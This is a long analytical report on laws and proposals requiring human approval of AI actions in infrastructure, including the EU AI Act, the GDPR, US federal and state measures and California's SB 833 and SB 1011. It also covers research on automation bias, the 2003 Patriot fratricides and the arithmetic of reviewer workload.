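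A maker can also claim an exemption for AI that poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does preparatory work for a human decision. The maker of the feeder software might argue that it qualifies because the operator decides. That argument looks weak if the operator has only seconds to respond, because the exemption is meant for AI that doesn't materially influence the outcome.

The Act doesn't apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A European army could therefore buy software that proposes targets and not have to meet any of the Act's duties. If a civilian agency used the same software to find survivors after an earthquake, the Act could apply to that use.

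### Two people for a face, none for a breaker

Article 14 requires makers of high-risk systems to ensure that the people overseeing a system can understand its limits, monitor it, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. The maker can build oversight measures into the system or specify them for the user to carry out. How much oversight a system needs depends on its risks, its autonomy and where it is used.

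None of this requires software to wait for human approval. Software that opens breakers after sixty seconds unless the operator cancels could comply, if the operator can see what it is about to do and can stop it. Software that acts in half a second could probably comply too, as long as people can monitor it and switch it off.

Only remote biometric identification needs confirmation by two people. Suppose a power company uses face recognition at its substations, assuming the law allows it. When the cameras match a visitor to a list of banned people, two trained staff must separately confirm the match before guards act on it, and the system's log must identify both staff members. The same company's AI could disconnect 50,000 customers without anyone confirming the decision. Speed explains part of the difference, because a visitor can wait while staff check a match, but an overloaded power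 line needs immediate action. However, an AI's proposal to drain a reservoir over two days needs no confirmation either, even though there would be time for it.

Article 26 covers the organisations that use high-risk AI. They must:

- follow the maker's instructions;
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- monitor the system, and suspend it and alert the authorities if they have reason to think it presents a risk;
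- keep the logs under their control for at least six months.

The duty to give overseers authority and support goes beyond most of the American rules, which require operators to be certified but don't regulate what they need to challenge a recommendation. An investigator could also learn more from the logs than from the voice recordings that American grid companies keep, which don't normally show what the software proposed.

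The Act regulates infrastructure AI less strictly than other high-risk uses in two ways. Users don't have to assess its effect on fundamental rights before using it, and people affected by its decisions have no right under the Act to an explanation.

A company that breaches these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a grid company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be €300 million. The duties bind named parties, authorities can demand the evidence and the penalty is large, so they meet every test for an enforced rule except that they do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027.

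Systems on the market by then are exempt from the high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities have a separate deadline. A private utility that installed a load-shedding tool in November 2027 and left its design unchanged could stay outside the rules for years. This gives it a reason to buy early and to avoid making major improvements.

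### When a score is already the decision

An older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), comes closer to requiring a human decision. Article 22, which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The EU's Court of Justice reads this as a general ban that applies even if nobody complains.

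Three exceptions allow a company to automate such a decision: if a contract with the person makes it necessary, if a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. A company relying on a contract or consent must at least let the person ask for human intervention, put their case and contest the result. That review comes after the decision, so it isn't human authorisation.

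European data protection authorities say in their guidelines that a decision is still "solely" automated if an employee just clicks "approve" on every result. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and the review can't be a token gesture.

The court considered who makes the decision in a case about a credit score. A German bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, the country's main credit-rating agency. When the applicant asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA gave only general information, citing trade secrecy, and argued that it only supplied scores while banks made the decisions. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a loan.

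In December 2023, in case C-634/21, the Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score was an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, SCHUFA could have said that it hadn't decided anything, and the bank couldn't have explained to the applicant a score that it hadn't calculated. Credit scores could still be lawful under one of the exceptions, and the ruling didn't set a percentage at which reliance becomes strong.

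Article 22 wouldn't apply to the operator who approved a list of fourteen feeders after eight seconds, because it protects individuals from decisions that use their personal data, not companies or power grids. But the court's reasoning would fit the case. If operators accept nearly every list, one could argue that the software makes the decision and the approval is a formality.

Article 22 would very likely cover a decision by software to disconnect a household through its smart meter after examining its payment record. If the software instead cuts the feeder that supplies the household, the household can't demand that a person review the decision, because the decision wasn't about that household in particular. This is so even though its power may stay off longer.

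Britain has loosened its version of the rule. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows most significant automated decisions if the organisation provides safeguards, including a way to obtain human intervention. It keeps tighter limits mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. But it defines a solely automated decision more carefully, as one with "no meaningful human involvement". To judge whether involvement was meaningful, an organisation must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling, such as scoring.

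### Washington regulates its own agencies

The United States has no general federal law requiring a person to approve what AI does in infrastructure. A legal commentary on Mondaq (2026) describes how executive orders on AI have changed. President Biden's October 2023 order directed agencies to assess AI's risks to critical infrastructure, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Trump's Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, is mainly about defence against AI-enabled threats. It includes a clearinghouse for sharing cybersecurity information with infrastructure operators, but the clearinghouse won't determine who must approve an AI tool's commands.

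The White House budget office does have a rule for the government's own AI, memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025. It applies to "high-impact" uses, where an AI system's output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Safety-critical functions in dams, electrical grids and traffic control are presumed to be high-impact. An agency can't avoid the label just by adding a human reviewer, so the test, as in the SCHUFA ruling, is how much the decision depends on the software.

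Under the memorandum, an agency that wanted to use AI to control a dam's gates would have to test it first, assess its likely impact, monitor it and train the operators. It would also have to provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe that limits the harm from a malfunction. The agency would decide what oversight is suitable, so it could require an engineer to approve each gate movement or have one engineer watch a screen.

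Agencies had until April 2026 to comply with the memorandum or stop using the system. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular use but must report the waiver to the budget office. The memorandum is an internal directive, which ranks between statute and voluntary guidance. It binds federal agencies but doesn't cover national security systems or the private companies that own most American power lines and pipelines.

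### Montana wants a policy

Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 requires only that an organisation using AI to control all or part of a critical facility develop a reasonable risk management policy. The policy must take account of a recognised framework, such as the voluntary one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. A plan the organisation has already prepared under federal requirements is enough.

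The bill as introduced would also have required a way to switch the AI off and return the facility to human control. Montana's legislators replaced that requirement with the duty to write a policy, which a company can do after the AI is running. A company could comply with a policy that gives nobody the power to approve or stop the AI's actions.

The rest of the Act mostly limits government regulation of computing. State restrictions on the lawful private use of computing must be necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest. A Montana regulator who wanted to require a person to approve each of a utility's AI commands might therefore have to show that a less restrictive rule wouldn't work.

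### SB 833: approval, unless it disrupts the AI

California has tried twice to require approval in advance. Both bills came from Jerry McNerney, a Democratic state senator, and neither became law.

SB 833, which he introduced in February 2025, covered state agencies that use AI to run or control access to critical infrastructure. *SB 833* (2025), a staff analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, reproduces the bill's July 2025 version. It would have required a person to monitor the AI in real time and approve "any plan or action" it proposed before execution. Each agency would have had to name at least one employee to run this oversight and, every year, take training and assess the system. A summary of each assessment would have gone to the state's Department of Technology but not to the public.

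The bill also had a large exception. If the agency's own oversight staff found that prior approval was "substantially disruptive to the operation of the covered AI system", the agency could review the AI's actions periodically instead. The bill set no interval for these reviews.

Suppose the state's transport department uses AI to time the traffic lights at 40 motorway entrances, adjusting each light every 30 seconds. At ten seconds per approval, the department would need 14 people working continuously to approve the 4,800 adjustments made each hour. An exception is clearly sensible here because requiring those approvals would not make anyone much safer.

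The test for an exemption was whether human approval would disrupt the AI, not the public service. The faster and more independently a system acted, the easier it would have been to exempt, even where a mistake could be serious. Exempt systems would still have needed real-time monitoring, but the bill didn't expressly give the person monitoring them the power to stop anything. An earlier version exempted only existing systems that a pause would destabilise.

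Oakland Privacy, a campaign group that supported the bill, argued that trial and error is not an option with critical infrastructure and that an accident would cost far more than the oversight. Opponents included the California Chamber of Commerce, the state's bankers and TechNet, which represents technology companies. Their arguments in the analysis concern a different part of the bill, which would have required reports of AI accidents. They feared that the state might leak trade secrets or publicise incidents before anyone had established the facts. McNerney dropped the reporting rules, and the committee's staff thought this removed the opponents' main concern.

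The remaining issue was cost. According to CalMatters' *SB 833* (2025), which collects the bill's official record, legislative staff estimated that state agencies together might spend tens of millions of dollars a year. The Office of Emergency Services alone expected to need six more employees and $4.6 million in the first year. The state's fire service reported that it already used human oversight for its AI tools but couldn't say what that cost.

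The Senate passed the bill by 37 votes to 0 on 3 June 2025. *Senate Approves McNerney’s Bill to Ensure Human Oversight of AI*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, claimed that it would be the first such law in the nation. Montana had already passed a law by then, but the claim is fair if it refers to human approval. An Assembly committee backed the bill by 15 votes to 0 in July. The bill then spent a year in the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which considers costs. On 13 August 2026 the committee held it without sending it to a vote of the full Assembly. The bill's starting date of 1 July 2026 had already passed.

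Even if SB 833 had passed, it would have covered only state agencies, so it wouldn't have applied to investor-owned utilities, and probably not to California's grid operator, a non-profit corporation. Agencies would also have had to recognise which of their systems it covered. When the Department of Technology asked 204 state bodies about high-risk automated decision systems, 198 replied and none reported having one. The survey used a different definition from the bill's, centred on decisions about people, but the committee's staff still found the result hard to reconcile with how widely agencies use AI.

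### SB 1011 and the recloser

In February 2026, McNerney turned to utilities with a new bill, SB 1011. *California lawmaker is trying again on AI in infrastructure* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) describes it as a second try. Several unions sponsored the bill, which was partly about jobs. It would have required utilities to give 180 days' notice before introducing software that materially changed employees' work, and to try retraining before any layoffs.

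The original version of SB 1011 had the strictest approval rule of any law or bill in this section. According to the Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' *SB 1011* (2026), electricity and gas utilities could use a "high-risk" automated decision system only if a person reviewed and approved its output, and the system couldn't carry out actions or update records by itself. A licensed engineer had to approve any output that amounted to an engineering decision. The utility would have to log everything the system did and, before relying on it, test it for 18 months with a person approving every change.

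The problem was the definition of "high-risk", which covered software that issued or prioritised actions such as switching, isolating faults or adjusting gas flow, whether or not the software used AI. The committee's staff warned that the definition would include the SCADA systems that utilities use to monitor their networks, the valves that shut off gas after an earthquake, and automatic reclosers.

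A recloser is a switch on a power line that cuts the current when it detects a fault, such as a branch touching the wire. It then restores power if the fault has gone. If a person took 30 seconds to approve cutting the current, it could keep flowing into the fault during that time and might start a fire. The committee's staff thought the bill might prevent utilities from following their own wildfire plans. The California Municipal Utilities Association, which represents publicly owned utilities, called the requirements "a de-facto ban".

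The bill's definition referred to software that assists or replaces "human discretionary decision-making". A utility could argue that a recloser doesn't replace human judgment, because no human ever had time to exercise any, but it is unlikely to want to rely on that argument if a line catches fire. People already control reclosers more usefully, by choosing their settings. In dry, windy weather, for example, utilities often turn off the automatic restoration of power so that a crew can inspect the line first.

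McNerney's May 2026 rewrite of the bill, described in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 1011* (2026), applied to AI models instead of all automated decisions and left the details to the California Public Utilities Commission. By January 2028, the commission would have had to set requirements for human review and approval of any AI that was high-risk, safety-sensitive or likely to have a material effect on operations. Utilities would have had to file plans showing how they complied. The commission could have demanded records and banned a model that would harm safety, reliability or affordability.

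This version was more workable but much less definite. The original required a person to approve each output. The new wording required approval of the AI and its "deployment and use", so the commission could have decided that one signature before a model went into service was enough. The floor analysis suggested that the commission might need to judge uses case by case, which would have let it treat a recloser differently from a tool that recommends shutting down a transmission line the next day.

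The changes didn't satisfy the bill's opponents. The Chamber of Commerce argued that the definition of an AI model was still broad enough to cover outage-management and power-plant control systems that utilities had used for decades. The definition included any machine-based system that can "infer from the input it receives how to generate outputs". The EU's definition is very similar, but the AI Act's recitals exclude systems that only follow rules written entirely by people. A similar exclusion in SB 1011 would have answered much of the Chamber's objection.

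Other critics doubted that the commission had the expertise to regulate AI models. The Southern California Public Power Authority objected that local public utilities would need a policy even if they used no AI. In support of the bill, McNerney argued that AI makes mistakes, which could cause equipment failures, outages or safety hazards if nobody oversees it.

The bill passed three Senate committees by votes of 13–3, 7–2 and 5–2. LegiScan's *CA SB1011* (2026) records that the Senate moved it to the inactive file on 28 May at McNerney's request, so it never had a floor vote. California's two-year legislative session ended on 30 November, and unfinished bills don't carry over, so supporters of either bill would have to start again.

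Even without a new law, the utilities commission could probably order a utility to have a person approve certain AI recommendations. According to the floor analysis, the commission already has broad authority over the safety and reliability of utilities, and has used it to require reports of serious accidents within hours. It hasn't adopted any safety requirements specific to AI in utility operations.

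### Arizona asks what utilities are doing

The Arizona Corporation Commission began by asking regulated electricity and gas companies and the larger water companies to describe how they use AI, including in planning, forecasting, storm response and buying equipment. It announced in *Commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson Opens Formal Inquiry* (2026) that the commissioner had opened a docket, or official file, on 24 March.

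The inquiry isn't hostile to AI. Its formal title refers to delivering energy and water "More Efficiently and Reliably". The announcement includes no specific question about who approves an AI system's recommendations, and the inquiry creates no duty to approve anything. Still, a regulator can't write a sensible rule about software operating valves without knowing which companies allow it, and California's experience suggests that it helps to find out before drafting.

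According to Mondaq, as of August 2026 no state utility commission had issued formal guidance on AI in utility operations, and Arizona was the only state to have opened an inquiry into the subject. The Arizona Corporation Commission has since held a workshop, and its *News and Updates* (2026) lists a summary dated 27 October. Connecticut may follow. Keller (2026), in *Conn. AG, Advocate Want Utility Regulator To Probe AI Use*, reported on 14 October that the state's attorney general and a ratepayer advocate had urged regulators to begin an "extensive" review.

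The EEPower opinion article *Arizona’s AI Docket Previews What Utilities Will Need To Prove* (2026) makes the most useful proposal in the Arizona debate. AI could monitor and recommend at full speed, but any action that changes the state of the grid would have to trace back to "a human decision or a human-approved protocol". The utility would also have to keep a tamper-proof record of every step.

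Allowing an approved protocol solves the recloser problem, because engineers have approved the recloser's settings. It also creates a loophole if a manager can approve a trained model as a "protocol" without knowing how it will behave in unusual conditions. A regulator could narrow the loophole by accepting only protocols whose actions an engineer can list in advance, and requiring a person to decide in all other cases. This rule would be stricter and easier to audit than NERC's advice that operators have "the final input".

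### Which laws require approval, and which are in force

| Law or proposal | What people must do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, remote biometric identification | Two people confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions | Duties apply from December 2027 |
| AI Act, infrastructure safety components | Oversee the system, with the power to override and stop it | Duties apply from December 2027 |
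| GDPR, Article 22 | Take a meaningful part in significant decisions about individuals, unless an exception applies | In force |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Provide suitable oversight of high-impact federal AI | In effect for federal agencies |
| Montana's Right to Compute Act | Write a risk management policy | In force |
| California's SB 833 | Approve each action, unless that disrupts the AI | Not enacted |
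| California's SB 1011, original version | Approve every high-risk output | Replaced by amendment |
| California's SB 1011, version of May 2026 | Give whatever approval the utilities commission requires | Not enacted |

Article 22 is the only law in the table that is both in force and likely to involve a person in a decision before it takes effect, but it doesn't protect power grids. For an American utility, any binding duty to have a person approve an AI system's action has to come from the rules of its own sector, a contract or a regulator's order. If none of these requires approval, the utility's managers decide whether to require it.

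## Does human approval catch a machine's mistakes?

A utility that requires a person to approve an AI system's recommendations assumes that the person will notice when one is wrong. Researchers have tested versions of this assumption since the 1990s, mostly on students, pilots and members of the public. People catch some errors but miss many that they had the information to catch.

### Reliable instruments that students ignored

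In the late 1990s, the psychologist Linda Skitka and two colleagues put 80 student volunteers in a basic flight simulator. Half had a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended what to do, and half had only the instruments. The instruments were completely reliable, but the computer was only very reliable. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that when the computer failed, the students who had it did far worse than those with only the instruments.

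When the computer didn't report a problem, students using it responded correctly about 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. Researchers call missing a problem in this way an error of omission. When the computer gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though their instruments contradicted it. This is an error of commission, and it is the only one of the two that an approval rule can prevent.

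Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, found that the computer modestly improved performance when it worked. A manager who looked only at average performance might therefore think that the human check was working well.

Professional pilots made similar errors in the experiments reported in *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues. Telling some pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of what they had been told, were more likely to compare the automation with other evidence and made fewer errors. The feeling may not have caused the checking, since careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

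Some pilots later remembered seeing evidence that had never appeared on their displays. An approver could therefore sincerely but wrongly tell investigators that the other readings agreed, which is a good reason to save what the screen showed.

Adding a second person doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. Later simulator experiments found the same bias in two-person crews, even with better displays and explicit training to verify the automation. If each person expects the other to check a recommendation, both may approve it without an independent check, and the log will still show two approvals.

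### Friend or enemy, in seven seconds

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each participant had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. Participants then usually saw an opinion attributed to an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether that opinion was right.

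Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from the AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. This fits the idea that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in a machine. But changing an answer wasn't always a mistake, because about half the advice was correct.

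In May 2025, researchers gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. It estimated that when the AI was wrong about the easier pictures, cadets switched to its answer 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the survey group.

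Military training may explain part of the difference, but the comparison can't show that it does. Cadets choose the army, and in practice, before receiving any advice, they identified aircraft correctly 77% of the time, against the public's 52%. Someone who is nearly guessing has more reason to accept help. The researchers adjusted for practice scores and still found a difference, but they couldn't adjust for everything that distinguishes a cadet from a civilian.

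The study also reports "algorithm aversion", or rejecting good advice, in about 44% of the cadets' trials. That figure seems to include every trial in which the AI was right and the cadet kept their answer, even if the cadet had agreed with the AI from the start, so it is a poor measure of how often cadets distrusted the AI.

### Better than the person, worse than the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It compared people working with AI against people alone and against AI alone, and measured each difference in standard deviations because the experiments used different scoring systems.

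| Comparison | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Person with AI, against the person alone | +0.64 |
| Person with AI, against whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| The same, in experiments where the person was better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, in experiments where the AI was better alone | −0.54 |

AI usually helped people, but on average the stronger of the two did better alone than they did together. Two of the cited experiments, by the same research team, illustrate the difference between the last two rows. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 69%. When it was to classify pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. This is probably because people who are good at a task also know when to ignore the machine.

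An organisation usually buys AI because it performs better than its staff at some task, and a person's final say is most likely to lower accuracy on those tasks. But average accuracy counts all mistakes equally, so it doesn't show whether people caught the rare errors that could destroy a transformer or kill civilians. Catching those errors may matter more than the overall score.

In *AutoAnalysis*, an update covering only generative AI (the technology behind chatbots), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find studies and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that allowed a comparison with AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone and AI alone.

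So newer technology hasn't obviously removed the problem, although this evidence has limits. The researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process. They also included only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to publish, so many of the experiments must have used models older than those on sale in October 2026. No published trial appears to have tested how well grid operators, reactor operators or military commanders catch current models' mistakes.

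### The Patriot crew's one minute

Investigators examined two failures by trained Patriot crews in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Patriot is an American air defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them and fires interceptors. On 22 March, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both men on board.

The Patriot's display showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at the crew. The crew electronically asked the object to identify itself, got no reply and fired. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), they had about one minute to decide and complied with their rules of engagement.

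Several things had already made it hard to catch the mistake:

- The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just the ones Iraq might have had.
- The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault that its crew didn't know about.
- The Patriot crew hadn't loaded the codes for a second identification method.
- Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they couldn't see the wider air picture.
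- Their training taught them to react fast and trust the system, and it hadn't focused on false alarms.

The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

In 2003, Patriot units put their launchers on standby so that commanders could take a second look before firing. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), written by an Army psychologist who had worked on the system since the late 1970s, describes how this safeguard failed on 2 April. Radar interference created a false missile track. An officer told the batteries to bring their launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them, not to approve a launch. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so one fired as soon as its launcher was ready. The interceptor searched for a missile that didn't exist, found an American F-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

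The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported that the largely automatic Patriot system engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and that none caused damage or deaths. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period. A system that mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile would have produced about four false alarms alongside the nine real attacks. The board thought Patriot's automatic procedures were better suited to a heavy missile attack than to airspace crowded with friendly aircraft, and it recommended more operator control.

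The Army later taught crews to question the system's classifications. Hawley was still seeing similar errors in tests by 2017, especially when events did not follow the script. He also described a requirement for "positive human control" that nobody had clearly defined and that could mean little more than having someone at the desk. In his view, a poorly trained crew turns an automated system into a "de facto fully automated system".

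### A thousand recommendations, fifty of them wrong

How much a reviewer helps depends on how many errors they catch and how many sound recommendations they reject. Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. A careful reviewer catches 60% of the wrong ones and a hurried reviewer catches 10%. Both reject 2% of the 950 sound ones.

| | No review | Hurried reviewer | Careful reviewer |
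|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations stopped | 0 | 5 | 30 |
| Wrong recommendations approved | 50 | 45 | 20 |
| Sound recommendations rejected | 0 | 19 | 19 |
| Total mistakes | 50 | 64 | 39 |
| Share of all recommendations rejected | 0% | 2.4% | 4.9% |

The hurried reviewer increases the total number of mistakes, because the 19 good recommendations lost outnumber the 5 bad ones stopped. The review is still worthwhile if approving a bad recommendation does more than 3.8 times as much harm as rejecting a good one (19 ÷ 5). For the careful reviewer, who stops 30 bad recommendations, the threshold is 0.63 (19 ÷ 30).

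An air strike on a school does far more harm than a postponed strike on a warehouse, so even a hurried reviewer could be valuable in targeting. But in load shedding, rejecting a sound list of feeders could lead to a much larger blackout. Rejecting correct information can also kill people. In 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected this.

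Rejection rates of 2.4% and 4.9% wouldn't tell an auditor which reviewer was careful, unless the auditor also knew which recommendations were wrong.

### Twenty-nine seconds each

The careful reviewer needs time to open the underlying data, compare it with another source and perhaps phone someone. The time available for each recommendation is:

time per recommendation = reviewers × minutes worked ÷ number of recommendations

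Suppose a proper check takes ten minutes, and reviewers work eight hours without a break:

| Recommendations per shift | Time for each with one reviewer | Reviewers needed for ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 10 minutes | 1 |
| 240 | 2 minutes | 5 |
| 1,000 | 29 seconds | 21 |
| 5,000 | 6 seconds | 105 |

If an organisation buys software that raises the number of recommendations from 48 to 1,000 but keeps one reviewer, the check can lose most of its value even though the rule is unchanged and the reviewer still approves every item. In the example, a reviewer who falls from the careful rate to the hurried one would stop 5 of the 50 errors instead of 30. The twenty-second reviews reported for the Israeli system Lavender would leave even less time, although Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong.

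A manager who can't hire 21 people could have five reviewers check 240 recommendations properly and release the rest. A random 240 would include about 12 wrong ones, of which the reviewers would catch about 7. If they instead checked the 240 the software was least confident about, and those included 40 of the 50 errors, they would catch 24. Choosing by confidence helps only if the software tends to be unsure when it is wrong. Either way, the organisation should record the other 760 as automatic releases, not human approvals, because nobody would have checked them.

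### When an approval protects the software

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that weak checks can also make it easier to introduce bad software. Many policies let a government use an algorithm as long as a person oversees the decision. If people can't do that job well, he argues, the policy reduces scrutiny of the algorithm without fixing its faults. An agency could answer criticism of an inaccurate tool by pointing out that an employee makes the final decision.

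Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, before adopting the tool. The public could then review the case. This would put the burden on the agency instead of the employee at the screen. The process suits a welfare office choosing software over several months better than an army that needs a countermeasure within days, but an army could still test its reviewers before a war.

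*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) is more concerned with who takes the blame. It compares the human operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator becomes a "moral crumple zone" that protects the technological system, because responsibility for an accident falls on a person who had only limited control over it.

The F-18 case fits her argument well. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who had ordered the launchers to "ready", arguing that there had been enough evidence to stop the interceptor after launch. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. A reprimand would have punished one officer without addressing the false track, the automatic mode or the training.

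Green and Elish show that a required approval can do harm, but that doesn't mean organisations should abolish approvals. Naming an approver at least gives investigators someone to question, and gives the approver a reason to ask for evidence beforehand. The empowered official in an arms-exporting company also has a right to investigate and refuse, so blaming that official for a careless signature is much fairer than blaming someone who had to decide in eight seconds from one screen.

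Human approval can also create a record and, when time allows, a useful delay. The officers who questioned the nuclear alarms of 1979 and 1983 kept the machines' mistakes from reaching a launch decision.

People also make many mistakes without AI. The American research organisation CNA (2018) attributes about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan to misidentification. In one case, soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. CNA concludes that requiring a person to make the final decision to fire won't eliminate the danger to civilians. It found that reducing the number of decisions operators have to make at that point worked better. This supports checking a target's identity well before an attack.

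### What would make the checks better?

The evidence for giving reviewers more time is limited. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people followed advice more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds both gave them less time and made the aircraft harder to see, so the effect of time alone is unclear. The Tornado inquiry provides stronger evidence, but only from one accident. The best argument for more time is practical, because a reviewer who has 29 seconds cannot complete a check that takes ten minutes.

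There is moderately strong evidence that independent information helps people catch a machine's mistakes, but they have to use it. Skitka's students had reliable instruments and often ignored them. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that the most effective designs make people engage critically with the machine's output and verify it independently. A control room could ask the operator to estimate how many megawatts to cut before it displays the software's list. Participants in the aircraft experiments also gave their own answer before they saw any advice, so people who see the recommendation first might do worse than those results suggest.

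Training has had promising but mixed results. Teaching students specifically about automation bias reduced their errors of omission in one set of simulator experiments, but training crews to verify the automation didn't eliminate their errors. The cadets' results are encouraging but don't isolate the effect of training. Patriot crews had mostly practised fixed procedures, and based on his experience with them, Hawley recommends using difficult cases to teach crews when to distrust the system.

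**Power to refuse.** There is little direct experimental evidence on how much the power to refuse helps. Participants in the aircraft experiments could reject any recommendation without penalty, and some still followed bad advice, so this power isn't enough by itself. It is still necessary, because a reviewer who can't refuse can't stop an error they spot. Reviewers at work may also face pressure that these experiments didn't reproduce, such as from a commander who wants a quick answer.

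A manager needs to know the AI's error rates to decide how many reviewers to hire, but it is less clear that knowing them helps the reviewers. West Point cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when researchers described an adviser as well tested, even though the researchers had assigned the description at random and it revealed nothing about whether the advice was right. A supplier's unsupported claim of "extensive testing" might have the same effect. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from showing people how confident the AI was.

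They found no significant benefit from explanations either, but their 2026 update links explanations to larger improvements over people working alone. The newer result is exploratory and may reflect other differences between the experiments. Relying on a fluent explanation as the main safeguard would be risky, particularly if the software generated it to support its own recommendation.

### From the laboratory to the control room

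The finding that people sometimes follow a machine against better evidence probably applies to control rooms and command posts, though the percentages apply much less well. This behaviour has appeared among students, members of the public, cadets and professional pilots, and the Patriot crews failed in a similar way.

Professionals have some advantages over survey participants. A certified grid operator has practised for years, works with colleagues and can phone a neighbouring control room, while a survey participant has only a few seconds to judge a picture and loses nothing by being wrong.

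Other differences make the real job harder. The adviser in the aircraft experiments was wrong about half the time, so participants had frequent chances to notice bad advice, whereas a grid operator might accept hundreds of good recommendations before a bad one appears. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more errors of this type when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. The Army general responsible for Patriot training described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", which a twelve-minute survey can't reproduce.

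The national laboratory's one-participant pilot can't show how certified grid operators would perform, so a company that wants to know will have to test its own staff. Airport security software already tests screeners by inserting images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real bags. Similarly, a utility could hide 50 wrong recommendations among 1,000 in its training simulator, spread over enough shifts to match the normal workload. Unlike the approval log, this test would show how well an operator catches errors. One who catches 60% would usually find between 23 and 37 of the 50, while one who catches 10% would usually find between 1 and 9.
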